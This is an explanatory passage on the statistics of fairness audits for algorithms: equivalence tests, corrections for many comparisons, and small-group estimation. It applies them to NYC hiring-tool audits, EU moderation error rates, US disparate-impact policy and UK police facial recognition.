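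To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie within the tolerance. Drug regulators use such tests to check that two medicines have equivalent effects. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends them for audits of insurance prices, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. With the third verdict, a company gains nothing by testing too few people, because it needs enough data to pass.

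Suppose the tolerance for live face recognition is 0.1 percentage points, or one extra false alert per 1,000 people. White women had no false alerts at either threshold, so the measured gap equals Black women's rate. For a watchlist of 18,000:

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap between Black and white women | 0.27 points | 0.08 points |
| 90% interval for the gap | −0.02 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.22 |
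| NPL's verdict | Not equitable | Equitable |
| Verdict of an equivalence test | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |

The intervals are rough, and probably too narrow, because so few people had alerts. If the true gap at 55 were 0.08 points, the laboratory would need to test about 4,000 Black women to have even a 50% chance of showing that the gap is within the tolerance.

Essex Police, which uses the software, commissioned this test and another by the University of Cambridge, and paused its deployments while it considered the Cambridge results. The force concluded in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that a threshold of 55 is equitable, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes", and said that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study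 finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the 188 participants. The Cambridge researchers wrote that this was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Essex Police may still be right that the risk is low. The watchlists it reports using hold about 1,900 to 2,600 people. For a list of 2,200, NPL's results at 55 imply a false alert for about 1 in 10,000 Black women who pass the cameras, and the interval for the gap lies well within the 0.1-point tolerance. The short watchlists therefore support the force's position better than the lack of statistical significance does.

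*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes formal findings from early screening. A regulator who may penalise a company should declare a violation only when the whole confidence interval lies above the tolerance. An auditor looking for emerging problems can accept more false alarms to miss fewer real gaps, and the paper provides a separate test for this purpose.

### False alarms from many comparisons

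At the 5% level, a comparison between two identical groups has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, with no real gap in any of them, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level.

NPL made no such correction, explaining that stricter significance levels raise the chance of missing a real difference and that correcting was beyond the report's scope. That is reasonable for a safety test, but the risk of missing real differences is also a reason not to treat a non-significant result as a pass.

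NPL's results for correct matches show how much the choice of test can matter. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94.3% of Black men on the watchlist and 86.5% of white men, the highest and lowest rates among six groups. A single test of all six groups gave a *p-value* of 0.15, meaning that if the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large 15% of the time. NPL therefore reported no significant difference.

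Comparing only Black and white men gives a gap of 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.002. That p-value is too low, because this comparison was picked as the largest of 15 after seeing the results. Multiplying it by 15 (the Bonferroni correction) gives about 0.04, which is still significant. The test of all six groups seems to have missed the gap partly because it assumes that people vary equally within every group, while Black men's rates varied much less than the others'. The Cambridge researchers also found that the software was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants, and this agreement between two tests is better evidence than either p-value. They tested it with actors walking past police vans, and it recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow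 Essex Police pause*.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when an auditor studies dozens of groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction depends on what the auditor wants to claim:

- *Certifying* that groups are treated acceptably requires the strictest standard, because a false certificate leaves people exposed to harm. Their method calculates a bound for every group at once, with, for example, a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct. It takes account of overlaps between groups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.
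- *Flagging* groups for investigation allows a looser standard. The auditor limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, which is the false discovery rate of the audit itself.

The auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which groups to flag, ranking their p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a limit of 10% wrong flags, the cutoff is 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the second, 1.5% for the third, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that meets its cutoff and flags that group and every group ranked before it.

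Cherian and Candès applied this method to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, covering every combination of race, sex and age group. They looked for groups with false positive rates more than 5 points above average and limited wrong flags to 10%. Among Black defendants, the problem was concentrated in the young, but the method also flagged nearly every other group under 25, a pattern that an audit of race alone would have missed.

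Certifying groups requires much more data. In one simulation, the method certified 15% of the groups that deserved a certificate when the test set had 100 cases, and 71% when it had 1,600.

### Why the gap between best and worst is too large

Many audits report the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, which chance almost always enlarges. Suppose six groups have identical true error rates, each measured with a standard error of 2 points. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will still average about 5 points. With two groups it would average 2.3 points, and with 20 groups 7.5. A platform can therefore seem to treat languages more unequally than age groups just because there are more languages.

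Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, and found that all of them exaggerate on average. They offer a correction for one of the six, the variance of the groups' rates:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

Suppose the six measured rates are 7%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 12% and 13%. Their variance is 5.2, and subtracting the squared standard error of each rate, which is 4, gives a corrected variance of 1.2. The typical spread between groups is then about 1.1 percentage points (the square root of 1.2) instead of 2.3. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor reports zero.

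A confidence interval for the corrected figure needs a second correction. Auditors often calculate intervals by *bootstrapping*, the random resampling that LinkedIn uses. Resampling adds more chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from the figure for each new sample. They tested this on 100 simulated groups with different true rates and sizes. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did so 10% of the time with no correction, 60% with one and 93% with both.

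One test used real census records to measure how often a model correctly identified people with high incomes. The model's rates seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups before the corrections, but afterward the intervals for these differences included zero. As in the Corsight test, that doesn't prove the model treats the groups equally.

The correction does not apply to the best-to-worst gap, and it does not show which group is worst served. An auditor who wants to report the gap can simulate groups of the same sizes with identical true rates and compare the measured gap with the gaps that chance produces.

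### Sharing information between small groups

Auditors often drop groups that are too small to give a reliable rate, which excludes the people a platform is most likely to serve badly. They can instead estimate each small group's rate with a model that also uses data from other groups, like the one that estimated travel distances in Santiago.

The simplest version pulls each group's measured rate towards the average, and pulls harder when the rate is noisier. The share of a group's distance from the average that the model keeps is

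true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + squared standard error)

With the figures above, that is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 4) = 23%. The worst group's measured rate of 13% is 3 points above the average of 10%, so its new estimate is 10.7%. If its standard error were 1 point instead of 2, the estimate would be 11.6%. Such estimates are more accurate on average, but they rely on the groups being similar, so a small group that the platform treats much worse will look almost normal.

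Another version uses the attributes that groups share. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a regression that estimates rates for combinations such as older Asian women, and reports that it is considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. The simplest such model estimates one effect for each attribute and adds them up, which assumes that a combination causes no extra harm.

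In the *Gender Shades* results for Face++, adding the effects of sex and skin type seen in the other three groups would predict an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but their actual rate was 34.5%. The paper uses goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a simple model matches the data, to find out which attributes and combinations matter. These tests can miss an extra harm to a small group, so an auditor should publish each small group's measured rate, with its interval, beside the model's estimate.

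### Spending a limited number of queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query or can send only a limited number. They can save queries by testing in batches and stopping once the answer is clear, but checking for significance after each batch raises the chance of a false alarm. If no gap exists, an auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches still has about a 14% chance of finding one. *Sequential* tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) combines these tests with a tolerance, for use by auditors who can send few queries.

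Another way is to choose the queries that reveal most. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured how much better a system ranks cases for one group than for another. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Their method works in rounds:

1. Send the system a small starting set of cases from each group.
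2. Train two stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest.
3. Query the cases on which the two models disagree most.
4. Repeat until the two models' gaps are close together.

The table shows the average number of queries needed to reduce the typical error in the estimated gap to a target. The comparison method picks cases at random within each group.

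| System | Target error | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| The same classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing people's occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| The same model | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings were much smaller on the commercial model, especially at the looser target. The true gap in that model was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 leaves its size very uncertain. The range between the two stand-in models depends on how well such models can imitate the system, so it is not a confidence interval. The auditor also needs to know the true answer and the demographic group for every case in the pool before starting, so the method saves queries but does not help an auditor who has too few labelled cases from a small group.

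Choosing queries this way also gives a platform more opportunity to cheat, since it may recognise an audit and alter its answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose queries that compare members of different groups without reconstructing the whole model, which makes it harder for an auditor to copy a company's product. They prove that a version of their method still works when the company falsifies some answers, as long as the chance of falsifying each one is below half, but a company that falsifies more than that can still hide a gap.

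## Reporting an audit and acting on it

Readers of an audit usually can't repeat it, so the report has to give them enough to check the arithmetic and see which choices shaped the result. It should state:

- the question, the system and its version, the dates of the test, and who paid for it;
- the numerator and denominator of each group's rate, not just the percentage;
- the source of the group labels (self-report, perception, official records or an estimate) and, for estimated labels, the method of calculating the gap;
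- how many people or cases the audit left out, and why;
- the reference population for a coverage rate, or the source of the ground truth for an error rate;
- the threshold the auditor tested and the one the platform uses;
- a confidence interval for each gap, and how many comparisons the auditor made.

A finding that follows this list might read: "In June, at its normal threshold, version 4 of the filter wrongly flagged 20 of 200 harmless posts by users who described themselves as Roma, and 50 of 1,000 by other users. Each post came from a different user, and three reviewers judged it. The gap is 5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.4). We left out 40 posts by Roma users because the reviewers disagreed about them." A reader can work out that if all 40 were harmless and the filter had passed them, the rate for Roma users would fall from 10% to 8.3%.

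The auditor should also show the platform a draft, because the platform may know of a mistake that nobody outside could find, as Experian did with its mailing-list tool.

### New York City's bias audits

Laws that mandate audits require only part of this list. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or sorts people applying for jobs or promotion, if the employer gives the software's output enough weight. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

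The central figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

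New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) works through an invented audit of a tool that screens résumés. These are four of its seven racial and ethnic groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
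| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

All seven groups pass the four-fifths rule, but auditors must also calculate the ratio for each combination of sex and race, and one of those combinations fails. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate. The 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example. Omitting it avoids alarm over a single applicant, but so would publishing it with a confidence interval, which would also keep the group in the comparison.

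The tool in the example also assessed 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know. The audit excludes them from every rate, and the rule requires only that it report their number. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such people could change a ratio if they all belonged to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely. But if the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, and the tool had rejected the 38 or so who were Black, the ratio would be 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer could narrow this range by also publishing how many of the 250 the tool selected.

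For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group scoring above the median of all applicants. Few employers, however, interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group, the ratio at the employer's cutoff is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

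Impact ratios also don't measure errors, because they compare selection rates among all applicants, qualified or not. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each group are qualified and a tool selects 40 people from each group. If all 40 are qualified in one group but only 20 are in the other, the false negative rates are 20% and 60%, and the impact ratio is still 1.

### What employers have published

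In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the legal definition. That definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, so two companies can use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because researchers can't tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law.

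Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures are fairly consistent, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and 14 for the combinations). If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

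Missing data are the larger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all of these applicants belonged to whichever group they were examining, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

Employers without enough records of their own may use other employers' records or invented test data. In one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result measures how the tool treats applicants. When an audit pooled several employers' records, readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that posted the audit.

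Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier figures disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws like this one require employers to keep old audits online, identify the version of the tool, and send every audit to a public archive run by the enforcing agency.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff tested its 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department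 has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the department now has more money and staff and a new research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists automated hiring tools among the things companies should inventory now. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

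### Moderation errors under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate content with software to publish indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate, but it does not require an outside auditor to calculate them. The largest platforms must publish these indicators twice a year and break them down by official EU language. The Act itself does not specify which denominator to use for the indicators.

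Platforms have often based their published error rates on appeals, dividing the automated removals they later reversed by all automated removals. The result resembles a false discovery rate, but it counts only the mistakes that users challenged and the platform admitted. Suppose a filter removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 removals in each are wrong. Speakers of the first language appeal half of the wrong removals and speakers of the second appeal a tenth, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated. If the platform reverses 80% of the appealed mistakes, the published error rates are 4% and 0.8%. The true rate is 10% in both, but the filter looks more accurate in the language whose speakers find it harder to appeal.

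Such a figure also leaves out the posts the filter let through. Without them, a reader can't calculate the chance that a harmless post is removed or the share of violating posts the filter misses. Languages are also a rough substitute for demographic groups. Turkish and Arabic are not official EU languages, so many migrants' posts fall outside the required breakdown, and a dialect spoken mainly by one ethnic group counts as part of the national language.

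Researchers could fill some of these gaps by using the Act's rights of access to data. Public data contain only posts that stayed up, so researchers can use them to find violations that the filter missed but not harmless posts that it removed. Measuring wrongful removals requires a sample of removed posts. A platform would normally treat these as internal data, which researchers were still waiting to access in September 2026.

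### US federal policy since April 2025

US employers also had a reason to audit apart from any audit law, because workers can bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act over hiring practices that aren't related to the job. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several federal agencies affirmed that existing civil rights laws apply to automated systems.

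Federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the government legal advice, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been reading Title VII unconstitutionally. Its opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Three weeks later, the EEOC rescinded two other documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

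The Justice Department argued in its announcement that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. An employer that saw an impact ratio of 0.75 might, for example, quietly favour the lower-scoring group to bring it up to 0.8. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer can keep a test that measures what the job requires if no less discriminatory alternative exists. On that reading, an employer with a low ratio should find out which part of the tool causes it and whether that part predicts job performance. The government's worry is better founded where employers treat 0.8 as a target, which the rule of thumb encourages.

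The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims. The Baltimore Sun's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) reports that job applicants are still suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, over AI tools that they say discriminate against older, minority and disabled people. New York's audits also continue. The city modelled its impact ratio on the federal guidelines but wrote the formula into its own rules.

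Burrows argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal reasons for employers to check that automated hiring tools work as advertised. Employers outside New York now have less reason to test for gaps, because the EEOC is no longer likely to act on a bad result. Publishing a low ratio also carries less federal risk than it did when Wright and colleagues warned that employers who posted audits might expose themselves to liability, but private lawyers could still use a published audit to sue.

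States are replacing some of the pressure, mostly without requiring audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two examples. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits, but allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers some reason to test and to keep good records of how they did it.

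### Passing an audit and then changing the system

An audit describes the system as it was during the test. The company may update the system the next month, for innocent reasons or to restore a gap it had hidden. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair a company could make its system without changing any answer the auditor had checked.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, so the gap in selection rates is zero. A company that wanted to favour men would switch the 500 rejected men to selected and the 500 selected women to rejected. Each case the auditor has checked blocks one switch at most. In general, the company can always add a gap of at least

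(cases worth switching − cases checked) ÷ size of the larger group

If the auditor checks the 200 cases the company would most like to change, the company can still switch 800 others and create a gap of 80 percentage points. The auditor would have to check 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants to rule out any increase. An auditor who picks 200 cases at random does worse, because only about half of them would block a switch.

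This is a worst case because it assumes that the company can give any answer to any applicant and doesn't mind hiring badly. When Verma and colleagues repeated the exercise with ordinary classifiers on student, credit and criminal justice data, the added gaps were smaller than the formula gives. Checking more cases reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor never comes back. A company that has changed its answers can't know which new cases an auditor will try. If it had created a gap of 20 percentage points around a selection rate of 50%, an unannounced check of 100 new applicants from each group would find a statistically significant gap about four times in five. Auditors can also examine decisions the company has already made about real people, which it can't change, though it may choose which records to hand over. New York's preference for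 historical data is therefore sensible. The weakness of its rules is that an audit stays valid for a year and employers needn't identify the version of the tool that the auditor examined.

Checking more cases costs money, and realistic ones, such as job applications or patient records, are often confidential. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that many auditors, such as hospitals, employers and charities, each query a system with their own cases. Each auditor would share only the number of queries about each of two groups and the number of positive decisions each group received. Adding up these counts before calculating each group's rate of positive decisions gives the same gap between the groups as if one auditor had held all the cases.

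In a simulation, 20 auditors tested a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic, and each separately estimated the gap between two religious groups. When the auditors' comments were similar, 90% of the estimates fell within a range of 0.14. When the comments differed greatly, the range was 1.81, almost the widest possible (a gap can run only from −1 to 1), and many auditors saw a gap in the wrong direction. Pooling the auditors' counts solves that problem, but nobody can check the counts that someone else sends. When two dishonest participants joined the 20 honest ones and sent invented counts, the model looked fair despite a true gap of 0.23.

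To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues limit how many queries each auditor can report in a round and give less weight to anyone whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Dishonest auditors tend to be less consistent because they have to keep adjusting their numbers to cancel out everyone else's, while honest auditors draw from the same cases each time. In tests, the defence cut the error in the estimated gap by up to 78%. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit of acceptable unfairness were harder to judge, since a small distortion could change the verdict. The design also assumes that dishonest auditors don't cooperate, but a company paying several of them could easily coordinate their reports.

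### The police threshold

An honest audit can also fail because the people who commissioned it don't like the consequences of acting on it. UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-search software was biased, over a year before the Home Office published the test results. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstruct what happened from police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold for a match, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

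According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police want leads from the searches, and the Home Office stresses that officers check every result. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a wrong match. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

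The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't settle the argument, because both figures are shares of all searches and count right and wrong matches together. The higher threshold saved the police work if most of the lost leads were innocent people, but made them miss suspects if most were the right person. The laboratory's tests, in which a higher threshold lost only a small share of true matches, favour the first explanation, but real police images are worse than the test photographs. Police could have found out by following up a random sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed and counting how many were correct for each group.

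The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to state which facial recognition threshold forces now use. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the technology's bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

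The Home Office said in December 2025 that the replacement software had been independently tested and had "no statistically significant bias". It planned to test the new software early in 2026 and start using it later that year, keeping the old system in service until then. As with the live face recognition test, the claim is reassuring only if the test included enough people from each group.
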